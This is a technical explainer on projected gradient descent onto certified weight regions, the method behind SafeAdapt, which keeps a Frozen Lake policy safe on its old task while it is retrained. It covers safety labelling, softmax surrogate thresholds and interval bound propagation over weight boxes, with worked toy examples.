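# Projected gradient descent onto certified parameter regions: keeping a policy safe while it is retrained

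## Retraining a safe policy, and the idea of a certified region

Projected gradient descent onto a certified parameter region is a method for retraining a neural network on a new task while keeping a safety property the network already has. An engineer first proves that every setting of the network's weights inside some region is safe. Retraining then runs as usual, except that when a step takes the weights out of the region, the program moves them to the nearest point inside it.

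In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained an agent to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes in the ice. The lake was a four-by-four grid with a start and a goal. They then moved the holes and retrained the same agent on the new lake. In ten runs with ordinary retraining, all ten agents reached the goal on the new lake, but nine fell into a hole when put back on the old one. This happened even though only the positions of the holes differed and the agent's input included a marker for which lake it was on.

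### States, actions and weights

Frozen Lake is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward instead of from worked answers. At each step the agent is in a state (here, its square and the marker for the lake) and takes an action (left, down, right or up). The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. A fall has no separate penalty, but it ends the attempt, so the agent can no longer earn the reward.

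A policy is a function that maps a state to a choice of action. Here a small neural network computes it, and the weights are the numbers in that network that training changes, written together as a vector θ. The Frozen Lake policy has two hidden layers of 64 units each, which comes to roughly 5,600 weights. For a state s the network puts out one raw score per action, the logit z_a(s), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

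π_θ(a | s) = exp(z_a(s)) / Σ_b exp(z_b(s))

Suppose the logits for left, down, up and right are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and there is a hole on the right. The probabilities are then about 61, 22, 14 and 3 percent. An agent that samples picks its action at random with these probabilities, so it steps into the hole about once in every 33 visits to that square. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest logit, which here is left, so it never steps into the hole. Agents normally sample during training to try out different actions, but the safety proofs for policies in the later sections assume that the finished agent acts greedily.

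Training searches for weights that make the expected total reward large:

J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ, 0.99 in these experiments, makes a reward worth slightly less for each step of delay. Fine-tuning means continuing the search on a new task, the downstream task, from the weights that the source task left behind. A policy-gradient method does this by running the policy and estimating how much better each action turned out than the average for its state, a quantity known as the advantage, Â. It then moves the weights in the direction

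g = average over the data of ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) · Â

and so makes the better-than-average actions more likely.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between running the current policy to collect data and making several passes of gradient steps over that data. Its objective gives no credit for pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive for a drastic change in any one round. But each round measures this ratio against the previous round's policy, so many small changes can add up to a completely different policy. The band also applies to action probabilities, while the certified regions in this report limit the weights themselves.

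### Forgetting

The retraining data all come from the new lake, but the policy uses the same weights for every state. A step that makes "right" more likely on one square of the new lake therefore also shifts the logits for squares of the old lake, and the objective has no term that measures the resulting damage.

This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a model learns something new. It has been studied since at least 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen wrote about it, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts continual learning, or learning tasks one after another, among the field's major unresolved problems. Forgetting is a nuisance in many applications, but it becomes a hazard when the forgotten skill prevented accidents. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) gives the example of an autonomous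 car that trains through the winter and must still be able to drive in snow after a summer of learning other things.

Training a policy for safety initially does not ensure that it stays safe when it is retrained. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that seeks reward subject to a limit on safety violations, on a sequence of tasks that included operating a faucet and pressing a button. Violations rose sharply when the faucet task gave way to the button task, and again when the button task returned. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting because the policy had already trained on the button task by then, while the first could have come from unfamiliarity with it.

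In the same experiment, a variant that used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) largely kept to its safety constraints. EWC estimates how much each weight mattered for the old task and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance the weight has moved. Such a penalty can work, but a large enough gain in reward on the new task outweighs it. On the frozen lake, EWC kept the agent out of the old holes in six runs of ten, which is better than one in ten but not reliable enough to trust an agent retrained this way.

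An engineer who wants more than that has a choice of when to act. She can secure safety before retraining, with a proof that covers every policy the retraining is allowed to produce. She can check safety after retraining, by examining the particular policy that came out. Or she can enforce safety while the policy runs, with a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A certified region secures safety before retraining.

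### A rectangle of safe weights

A policy with two weights is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose the lake has only one state, a square beside a hole. The weights are w₁, the logit for stepping away from the hole, and w₂, the logit for stepping in. A greedy agent is safe exactly when w₁ is larger than w₂. If we plot w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, the safe settings are all the points below the diagonal w₁ = w₂, and the current weights are one point, say (3, 1).

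We can draw a rectangle around that point, with w₁ from 2.1 to 3.9 and w₂ from 0.1 to 1.9. The whole rectangle is safe because its smallest w₁, 2.1, is larger than its largest w₂, 1.9. This one comparison covers all the infinitely many points in the rectangle, so we don't have to check them individually.

Retraining begins. On the new lake the hole has gone and the quickest route leads straight across that square, so a gradient step moves the weights to (2.6, 2.8). With those weights the agent would walk into the hole on the old lake. The training program therefore replaces the point with the nearest one in the rectangle, which is (2.6, 1.9). The move in w₁ stands, and the move in w₂ stops at the edge. Training goes on from there, and the program repeats the correction after every step. In general notation, with T for the permitted region, the correction is the projection

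Π_T(θ) = the point θ* in T that minimises ‖θ* − θ‖

The proof does not depend on the new lake. It holds for every point in the rectangle, however the weights got there, so it holds for any data and any training algorithm as long as the weights are projected back into the rectangle after each step. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents this independence as a main advantage, since training algorithms change much faster than safety requirements.

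Keeping the policy safe on the old task can limit what it learns on the new one, as the toy case also shows. With only two weights and no input identifying the lake, the agent can never take the shortcut on the new lake, because its safe behaviour on the old lake also determines what it does on the new one. A network with thousands of weights has far more ways to meet the requirements of both lakes, though no theorem guarantees that retraining will find one inside the region.

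Some safe settings also fall outside the rectangle. The point (4.5, 1) is safe, but the projection would still move it to (3.9, 1). Logicians call a proof method sound if it never certifies anything unsafe, and complete if it certifies everything that is safe. The argument for the rectangle is sound, but the rectangle leaves out most of the area below the diagonal, and no rectangle could fill that area. With real networks, the proofs can exclude more safe settings, because a method that uses rough bounds can fail to certify a safe rectangle.

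Unsoundness is much the worse of the two errors, because an unsound method can certify a policy that sends the agent into the hole. An incomplete method only leaves less room to learn, though it can leave none at all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observe that if the starting weights are safe, the region containing only those weights always qualifies, and it allows no retraining. Much of the work on the method therefore goes into finding large regions.

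### From Bayesian networks to policies

Proofs about whole rectangles of weights began with a different question. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has one fixed value for each. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, wanted to know how likely it is that a network drawn from such a distribution gives a safe output for every input in some set, for instance for every slightly disturbed version of one image:

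P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f^w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T )

Here T is the set of inputs (not the region of weights above), S the set of safe outputs, and f^w the network with weights w. They showed that this probability equals the share of the distribution that falls on safe weights. Computing the full set of safe weights is impractical in general, because even checking whether one fixed network is safe is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows very quickly in the worst cases. Instead, they drew sample weights, built a rectangle around each, and passed intervals through the network layer by layer to check that every output stayed in S. Adding up the probability of the non-overlapping rectangles that passed gave a guaranteed lower bound on P_safe. The method handled networks with millions of weights in a few minutes. However, they used the rectangles only for measurement and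 did not train a network inside them.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* took that step in 2022 with InterContiNet, an algorithm that gives each task a hyperrectangle of weights (a rectangle in many dimensions) and requires each new one to lie inside the one before. Because the regions are nested, the loss on an old task can never exceed the worst value inside that task's own hyperrectangle, whatever the network learns later. The method uses hyperrectangles because the regions of weights that do well on a task have irregular outlines, and finding where two such regions overlap is NP-hard. When two hyperrectangles overlap, the overlap is another hyperrectangle that is easy to compute from their edges. InterContiNet was applied to classifiers and protected their performance on earlier tasks.

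In December 2025 Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues separated the region from the training algorithm and made it an object of study in its own right, under the name "locally invariant domain". This is a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current θ and satisfies

E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where φ scores the network's behaviour on an input x with correct answer y (lower is better), and δ is the worst acceptable average. In their experiments φ is one minus the accuracy. They treat a step of InterContiNet as an early computation of such a domain, and object that it settles for any valid region when it should look for the largest. That is a rival's description, but the reasoning behind it holds up: the best policy in a larger region that contains a smaller one is at least as good on the new task as the best policy in the smaller.

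An average suits a classifier that may get a few images wrong, but not an agent crossing a lake, where one bad square is enough to fail. SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, extends the framework to reinforcement learning and replaces the average with a requirement on each state: wherever some available action is unsafe, the greedy action must be safe. Unlike a fixed set of images, the states an agent meets depend on its policy, so retraining changes the data used to test its safety. SafeAdapt therefore lists all the safety-critical states in advance, including those the current policy never visits. It claims to provide the first certificate in weight space that protects safety on the source task while a policy adapts to another. The paper continues the work of the 2020 and 2025 papers, which Matthew Wicker also co-wrote.

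### Two meanings of "Rashomon set"

SafeAdapt calls its certified region a "Rashomon set", which will mislead readers who know the term from statistics. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman used the title in 2001 to describe a common situation in data analysis, in which many quite different models describe the same data about equally well.

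A Rashomon set, in the established sense, is the set of those nearly equally good models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as all models whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a chosen reference model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, the work that SafeAdapt cites for the term, measure from the best model on the training data instead:

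R = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration and L the loss on the training data. That usage is very much alive, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) follows it. SafeAdapt's definition mentions neither loss nor a best model. It asks only that every policy in the set be safe.

One can reconcile the two definitions by taking the loss to be the share of safety-critical states in which the greedy action is unsafe, and setting ε to zero. Since the source policy already has a loss of zero, the Rashomon set in Semenova and colleagues' sense is then the set of all safe policies in the class, and SafeAdapt's region is a box of weights whose policies all belong to it. But with any ordinary measure of performance as the loss, the definitions differ, because SafeAdapt's set can include an agent that moves back and forth at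 the edge of the ice forever, never reaching a goal or entering a hole.

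## Writing the safety rule as a condition on the policy's outputs

To prove that a whole region of weights is safe, a program needs a definition of "safe" that it can compute from the network's outputs. SafeAdapt builds one from a list of the actions the agent must avoid in each state of the source task.

### Labelling the actions

The engineer supplies a labelling function U(s, a). It returns 1 if taking action a in state s can lead to an unsafe event, such as a fall into a hole, and 0 if it cannot. Two definitions follow from it:

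A_safe(s) = the actions a available in s with U(s, a) = 0

S_sc = the states s in which at least one available action has U(s, a) = 1

S_sc is the set of safety-critical states, and A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. A policy counts as safe if, for every state s in S_sc, the action with the highest logit is in A_safe(s). The other states need no condition because every action in them is safe.

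Gymnasium, a public library of test environments for reinforcement learning, includes a standard four-by-four lake, and its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, numbers the squares from 0 to 15:

| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (goal) |

Suppose for now that the ice is not slippery, so the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, and that it stays where it is if it walks into the edge of the grid. Eight squares are then safety-critical:

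| Square | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | left, right, up |
| 3 | down | left, right, up |
| 4 | right | left, down, up |
| 6 | left, right | down, up |
| 8 | down | left, right, up |
| 9 | up | left, down, right |
| 10 | right | left, down, up |
| 13 | left | down, right, up |

The table omits squares 0, 2 and 14 because they have no hole next to them. The engineer states one rule, that moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe, and a program builds the table by applying that rule to every square.

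The program can finish only if the number of states is finite, and even a finite list can be long. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's other test environment, an agent collects safe apples on a grid and has to avoid poisoned ones. Each state records the contents of every cell, so the list needs entries for different arrangements of the agent and the apples, not just one per cell.

Each entry is also a complete input to the network, which on the frozen lake consists of the square and the marker for the old lake. The rule therefore does not directly constrain what the agent does on the same square of the new lake, although the network uses most of the same weights for both inputs.

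### Every critical state, visited or not

A greedy agent that goes from the start through squares 4, 8, 9, 13 and 14 to the goal never visits square 3, so it makes no practical difference if its highest logit there is for "down", into the hole. It might therefore seem enough to check only the squares that the agent crosses.

But the route depends on the weights, so nobody can know before retraining which route the agent will take. One gradient step could raise the logit for "right" at the start, and the agent might then walk along the top row to square 3, which nobody checked.

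That is why SafeAdapt imposes the rule on all of S_sc. Anisimov and colleagues accordingly use two measures of safety. The critical-state safety rate is the share of safety-critical states in which the greedy action is safe:

Φ_sc(π) = (1 / |S_sc|) Σ_{s in S_sc} φ_safe(s)

where φ_safe(s) is 1 if the greedy action in s is safe and 0 if not. The trajectory safety rate is the share of complete runs in which the agent never takes an unsafe action. The agent in the example has a trajectory safety rate of 1, because it always takes the same safe route, but a critical-state rate of only 7/8. The certificate requires a critical-state rate of exactly 1, and this makes the trajectory rate 1 as well, wherever the agent starts.

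A source policy that never falls can still fail the stricter requirement before retraining begins, because training only for reward doesn't necessarily teach an agent to act safely on squares it has stopped visiting. Anisimov and colleagues therefore give the source policy a round of supervised training on the list. For Frozen Lake, this training raises the probability of the allowed actions until the policy is safe in every critical state. If this doesn't succeed, the algorithm stops, because a certified region can't contain unsafe weights.

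### States with no safe action

The labels in the table are based only on the agent's next move. This is enough when the ice is not slippery, because every square the agent can stand on has at least one safe action, and that action leads to another square with a safe action. An agent that follows the rule therefore never falls in.

The argument fails if the agent can reach a state where every action is unsafe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Under one-step labels, accelerating would count as safe until the last moment, and then every action would count as unsafe. SafeAdapt rules out such cases by assuming that each safety-critical state has at least one safe action.

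Slippery ice violates that assumption. In Gymnasium's default setting, the agent moves in the chosen direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. Square 6 lies between two holes, so every action there is risky. If the agent chooses up or down, it may slip sideways into either hole, and if it chooses left or right, it may go straight into one. Square 2, directly above, has no hole next to it, so the one-step labels permit all four moves, including the step down into square 6.

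The remedy is to compute the labels backwards from the failures. Researchers who build shields do this by solving a safety game, in which the agent picks actions and an imagined opponent picks whichever of the possible outcomes is worst. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not failures.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the set.
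3. Repeat the removal until the set stops shrinking.

The states that remain form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid failure forever. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) defines an action as safe if it is in the "maximally-permissive winning strategy", which allows every action that some winning strategy would allow. In the procedure above, these are the actions that cannot lead out of the winning region. If U(s, a) is 0 for exactly these actions, every state in the winning region has a safe action by construction, and the induction works again. Building and solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states.

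On the slippery lake, the labels leave the agent no safe way to reach the goal. The first pass removes square 6. Square 10 goes next, because its only action without an immediate risk of a fall is "left", and that action can make the agent slip up into 6. Square 9 follows, then 8 and 13, then 4 and 14. Apart from the goal, only the top row is left, and its only safe action is "up". An agent that follows these labels keeps choosing "up" and slides left and right along the top row forever, without falling.

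A task like this needs a rule that tolerates some risk. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks an action if its probability of staying safe falls too far below that of the safest action. A parameter δ sets the strictness, from 0, which blocks nothing, to 1, which allows only the safest actions. One could also derive SafeAdapt's labels from such a shield, but the certificate would then guarantee only that the agent takes permitted actions, which could still lead it into a hole.

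Anisimov and colleagues mention labels from a synthesised shield as future work, partly because shields can express rules about sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. A label on the current state and action can express this only if the state includes how long the valve has been open. Looking ahead also requires a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the model can be coarse if it errs on the side of caution.

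### The exact rule and its surrogate

Once the labels exist, the rule for a single state is

φ_safe(s) = 1 if argmax_a z_a(s) is in A_safe(s), and 0 otherwise

assuming that no two actions tie for the highest logit. This describes the desired behaviour exactly, but it is awkward to optimise. A small change in the weights usually leaves the top action as it was, so φ_safe stays constant and its gradient is zero. At the point where the top action changes, φ_safe jumps and has no gradient at all. The search for a large region needs a quantity that changes gradually as the policy comes closer to an unsafe choice.

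SafeAdapt uses the total softmax probability of the safe actions as this surrogate:

φ̃(s) = Σ_{a in A_safe(s)} π(a | s)

In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and a hole on the right, the surrogate is about 0.97. A high total does not always mean that the top action is safe, because several safe actions might share the total while a single unsafe action beats each of them. With m safe actions in the state, the policy is certain to be safe if

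φ̃(s) > m / (1 + m)

The proof compares the most probable safe action with the most probable unsafe one. If the m safe actions together have more than m/(1 + m) of the probability, their average is more than 1/(1 + m), so at least one of them has more than 1/(1 + m). The unsafe actions together have less than 1 − m/(1 + m) = 1/(1 + m), so each of them has less than that. The most probable action is therefore safe.

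No lower threshold would guarantee safety. If m safe actions and one unsafe action all have probability 1/(1 + m), a tiny shift in probability towards the unsafe action makes the policy unsafe but leaves the surrogate just below the threshold.

SafeAdapt uses one threshold for all critical states. It compares the smallest surrogate in any of them with M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. This is valid because m/(1 + m) rises with m, so a policy that exceeds the threshold for M also exceeds it for every smaller m. On the lake without slipping, M is 3, so the threshold is 0.75 even in square 6, which has two safe actions and would need only 0.67 on its own. The threshold approaches 1 as M grows and is about 0.99 when M is 100, so the test becomes very demanding for an agent with many safe actions.

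### What a low surrogate means

A policy below the threshold may still be safe. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of a state with one safe action at probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones at 0.1875 each. The greedy agent takes the safe action, but the surrogate is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5.

Part 4 of Proposition 1 in the paper's main text, labelled "non-completeness", wrongly states that a surrogate at or below the threshold implies an unsafe policy. The example just given, from the paper's appendix, is a counterexample. Judging by the label, the intended claim was probably only that a low surrogate proves nothing. The error does not affect the safety theorem, whose proof uses only part 3, which states that a high surrogate implies a safe policy.

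The appendix also derives a correct test for unsafe policies. If a state has K actions, m of them safe, then a surrogate below 1/(1 + K − m) guarantees that the top action is unsafe. For a square with three safe actions out of four, the policy is certainly safe if the surrogate is above 0.75 and certainly unsafe if it is below 0.5. Between these values, the surrogate alone doesn't show whether the policy is safe.

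Within that middle range, raising the surrogate can even do harm. Suppose the first two of three actions are safe and the third is unsafe:

| Policy | Action 1 (safe) | Action 2 (safe) | Action 3 (unsafe) | Surrogate | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | safe |
| B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | unsafe |

The change from A to B raises the total probability of the safe actions by 0.01, but it also moves probability from the first safe action to the second, so the unsafe action becomes the most probable. An optimiser that only increased the surrogate could make this change. SafeAdapt therefore treats the threshold, here 2/3, as a constraint, which neither A nor B meets.

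### Temperature

The surrogate's only adjustable parameter is the softmax temperature τ, which divides every logit before the softmax is applied. Because τ is positive, the division preserves the order of the logits, so τ doesn't affect which action a greedy agent takes, only how strongly the probabilities favour the top action. As τ falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to that action and the surrogate approaches the exact rule. As τ grows, the probabilities even out and the surrogate approaches m/K, which never exceeds the threshold.

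A lower temperature can therefore certify a safe policy that is not certified at τ = 1. In the example with 0.25 against four times 0.1875, the surrogate rises to about 0.51 at τ = 0.2 and passes. Policy B's surrogate instead drops to about 0.07 at τ = 0.01, because the unsafe action then gets nearly all the probability. The threshold proof works at any temperature, so τ cannot make the certificate unsound. But a very low τ brings back the flat stretches and sudden jumps that the surrogate was meant to remove.

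In their experiments, Anisimov and colleagues choose the smallest T between 10 and 1,000 at which the policy meets the constraint. T probably multiplies the logits, which makes it the inverse of τ. If T divided them, larger values would flatten the probabilities, and searching upwards from 10 would make little sense.

### The supervised form

For a classifier, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require the expected error on the old task to stay at or below δ, the limit from their definition of a locally invariant domain. They call a retraining procedure "δ-safe" if it respects this limit for any new dataset. Because that dataset could come from an adversary, the definition does not guarantee any level of performance on the new task. Here δ is an upper bound on error, whereas SafeAdapt uses it for the lower bound on its surrogate.

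Accuracy has the same flat stretches and jumps as the exact safety rule, so the search for a region uses "soft accuracy", the average probability the network gives the correct class. This is SafeAdapt's surrogate with one safe action per input, but averaging weakens the guarantee. The network can give the correct class a probability of up to 0.5 and still misclassify the input, so a soft accuracy of 0.9 guarantees a true accuracy of only 0.8. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use soft accuracy only during the search and base the final certificate on true accuracy.

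A limit on the average error also doesn't restrict which inputs a classifier gets wrong. A classifier of handwritten digits can satisfy a 5 percent limit and still get half the sevens wrong, if the ten digits are equally common and it makes no other mistakes. For hate-speech classifiers, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead constrain the average of the per-class accuracies, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. SafeAdapt can require zero errors because it lists every critical state, while a classifier's expected error has to be estimated from a sample of inputs.

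## Proving that every policy in a box of weights is safe

Testing one fixed set of weights takes a single run of the network per state. A program can test a whole box at once with interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper limits on each unit's value that hold for every set of weights in the box.

### Fixed input, moving weights

In ordinary robustness verification, the weights are fixed and the input varies. For example, each pixel of an image may change by up to ε, and the proof must show that the classification stays the same. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the usual first step, which turns a box of inputs around x₀ into a box of first-layer values with centre W x₀ and half-width |W| ε, where W holds the layer's weights. SafeAdapt instead fixes the state and varies the weights. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization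 Bounds* (2026) also passes a fixed test input through interval weights, but does so to bound how much the loss could differ if up to k training examples had been different.

Proving that every policy in a box of weights is safe is harder than proving it for one policy, because from the second layer on, an unknown weight multiplies an unknown value from the layer before. With fixed weights, each layer multiplies unknown values by known constants, and only the activation functions are non-linear. Exact verifiers for ReLU networks often translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, which cannot include products of two unknowns.

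Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether every set of weights in a box is safe is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. The problem is just as hard when the input is fixed or the box is very narrow. The proof relies on networks that use one weight in two places, as convolutional networks do. It is not known whether the problem is as hard for networks without shared weights, such as the Frozen Lake policy. IBP avoids the difficulty by computing limits that may be too wide but are never too narrow.

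### One layer at a time

Layer k of the network computes

ẑ_k = W_k z_{k−1} + b_k, then z_k = σ(ẑ_k)

Here b_k holds the biases (constants added to each unit, each with its own interval), σ is the activation function, z_0 is the state, and the last ẑ holds the logits.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues multiply intervals with a rule that Siegfried Rump published in 1999. It writes every interval as a midpoint and a radius. If the matrix A lies within A_r of A_μ, and B within B_r of B_μ, entry by entry, then

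AB lies within |A_μ| B_r + A_r |B_μ| + A_r B_r of A_μ B_μ

The three terms cover changes in B alone, in A alone, and in both together. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same rule because standard propagation techniques do not handle intervals on inputs and weights at the same time.

For one state, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The state is known exactly, so its radius is zero and the first layer's values lie within W_r |s| of W_μ s, plus the interval for the biases. On the frozen lake most inputs are zero, so only the weights for the current square and the lake marker matter here.
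2. An activation function such as ReLU or tanh never decreases as its input grows. The program therefore applies it to the lower and upper limits and gets valid limits for the result.
3. The next layer multiplies its interval of weights by these limits, and so on to the logits.
4. Every safe action's logit then takes its lower limit, and every unsafe action's logit its upper limit.

This last combination is the worst case. The surrogate from the previous section, the total probability of the safe actions, rises with every safe logit and falls with every unsafe one. Its value at the worst-case logits is therefore a lower bound for every policy in the box. The box passes only if this bound meets the threshold in every safety-critical state.

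Rump's rule uses four matrix products for every one in an ordinary forward pass. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore say it requires at most four times as much computation as a forward pass, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives the same factor.

The rule has a small defect. It always returns an interval centred on the product of the midpoints, and the true range of a product is usually lopsided. If two numbers both lie between 1 and 3, their product lies between 1 and 9, but the rule gives −1 to 9. Wicker and colleagues used endpoint arithmetic in 2020, which takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the endpoints and so gets each single product exactly right. After a ReLU this need not cost more. No value is negative there, so the sign of a weight's limit decides which endpoint to use:

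lower limit = max(W^L, 0) z^L + min(W^L, 0) z^U

The superscripts L and U mark lower and upper limits. The upper limit has the same form, so there are again four matrix products in all.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

This made-up network shows how loose the limits can be. It has one input, fixed at 1, and one hidden ReLU unit with weight v = 1 and output h. The safe action's logit is p·h with p = 2, and the unsafe action's is q·h with q = 1. There are no biases, and each of the three weights may move by up to α in either direction. How large can α be before the box contains an unsafe policy?

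If α is below 1, h is positive, so p·h is larger than q·h exactly when p is larger than q. The smallest p is 2 − α and the largest q is 1 + α, so every policy in the box is safe if α is below 0.5. This limit is exact because the two logits can tie at 0.5.

IBP first bounds h between 1 − α and 1 + α, then bounds each logit separately. With one safe and one unsafe action, the surrogate's threshold is 1/2, so the box passes if the safe logit's lower bound exceeds the unsafe logit's upper bound.

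With endpoint arithmetic, the test is

(2 − α)(1 − α) > (1 + α)(1 + α)

which multiplies out to 2 − 3α + α² > 1 + 2α + α². The squares cancel and leave α < 0.2.

With the midpoint-radius rule, the safe logit lies within 2α + α + α² of 2, so its lower limit is 2 − 3α − α². The upper limit of the unsafe logit is still 1 + 2α + α². The test becomes 2α² + 5α < 1, which holds for α below (√33 − 5)/4, or about 0.186.

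| Calculation | Lowest safe logit | Highest unsafe logit | Certifies α below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint-radius | 2 − 3α − α² | 1 + 2α + α² | 0.186 |
| Endpoints | 2 − 3α + α² | 1 + 2α + α² | 0.2 |
| Exact comparison | (not bounded separately) | (not bounded separately) | 0.5 |

The lopsided products account for the small step from 0.186 to 0.2. The large step to 0.5 comes from the hidden unit that both logits share. At α = 0.3, for example, endpoint arithmetic rejects the box because it puts the safe logit as low as 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19 and the unsafe one as high as 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. The first value needs h = 0.7 and the second needs h = 1.3, but both logits use the same h, so no policy in the box produces the combination that IBP rejects. If h is 0.7, the unsafe logit is at most 0.91, and if h is 1.3, the safe logit is at least 2.21.

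Subtracting the logits before bounding them solves the problem here with little extra computation. Their difference is (p − q)·h, and its lower limit is (1 − 2α)(1 − α), which is positive for α below 0.5. Robustness researchers routinely bound logit differences this way. Wicker and colleagues suggest the corresponding step for weight intervals, which is to merge the last layer with the safety condition, and describe the gain as slight. The formulas of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound each logit separately.

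The subtraction removes only the sharing in the last layer. Suppose h feeds two more ReLU units through the weights p and q, and each logit copies one of those units. The two units already have separate intervals before the logits are subtracted, so the limit drops back to 0.2.

### Where the bound is exact

If the network is a single linear layer, IBP gives exact logit bounds for a given input. The logit of action a is Σ_i W_ai x_i + b_a, and it is lowest when every weight on a positive input is at its lower limit, every weight on a negative input is at its upper limit, and the bias is at its lower limit. The box contains this combination of weights and bias. Each action has its own row of weights and its own bias, so all the safe logits can be at their lowest while all the unsafe ones are at their highest. If the comparison of these logits fails, the box contains a policy whose top action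 is unsafe or tied. The midpoint-radius rule is also exact, because the input's radius is zero.

For SafeAdapt's rule, the check is also exact for a whole list of states, because a box is safe if it is safe in each state, so the program can examine the states one by one. But bounding average accuracy one input at a time can give too low a result. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w between −1 and 1, and gets the input 1 right if w > −0.5 and the input −1 right if w < 0.5. For each input, some w in the interval gets it wrong, so bounding the inputs separately certifies an accuracy of zero. But no w gets both wrong, so the true worst accuracy is 50 percent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues average such separate bounds, so their certificates can be too cautious even for a linear layer.

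### Why depth and width loosen the bound

We can lengthen the example network by placing more hidden units in a chain before h, each with weight 1 and the same half-width α. The extra units scale both logits alike, so the true limit remains 0.5. But the interval for h widens with every layer, and endpoint arithmetic on the separate logits certifies less and less:

| Hidden layers | Certifies α below | True limit |
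|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.5 |

In wider networks, a unit's radius includes the radii of all the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the absolute value of the connecting weight. With 64 incoming weights of average size 0.1, the radius grows about 6.4-fold per layer, not counting the movement of that layer's own weights. Some of this growth may be real, but some comes from ignoring cancellation. Suppose one early unit can vary by r and n later units copy it. If half of the copies feed a logit with weight 0.1 and the other half with weight −0.1, their effects cancel and the logit does not move. IBP treats the copies as unrelated and allows the logit to move by 0.1·n·r in each direction, so doubling the number of copies doubles the error.

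Loose intervals restrict the weights near the input most, because the intervals for those weights pass through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect certified boxes to be wider in the late layers than in the early ones, and in sufficiently deep networks the early layers may be effectively frozen. They also attribute the numerical problems of InterContiNet, a 2022 algorithm that nests one box of weights inside another, to loose intervals. InterContiNet's learning-rate setting ranged from 10³ down to 10⁻²⁰ across experiments. The diagnosis comes from researchers proposing a competing method, but a range of 23 orders of magnitude is hard to explain as ordinary tuning.

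### One safe action for the whole box

The test would be stricter than the safety rule even if the limits on every logit were exact. Under the rule, one policy in the box may step left in a state where another steps right, provided both moves are safe. The test requires each state to have a single safe action that outscores every unsafe action throughout the box. This is because the worst-case logits combine the lower limits of safe actions with the upper limits of unsafe ones. When the surrogate exceeds its threshold at these logits, the highest logit belongs to a safe action, so that action's lower limit is above every unsafe upper limit. Anisimov and colleagues plot the intervals for their Frozen Lake policy, and every state has such an action.

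The test can fail even when every policy in the box is safe, as a second made-up network shows. Its hidden unit h can take any value from 0 to 2, and all its other weights are fixed. The safe action "left" has the logit h, the safe action "right" has 2 − h, and the unsafe action "down" always has 0.9. At least one safe logit is always 1 or more, so every policy in the box is safe. The test still fails because each safe logit can fall to 0. Subtracting the logits doesn't help, because neither safe action has a higher logit than "down" everywhere in the box.

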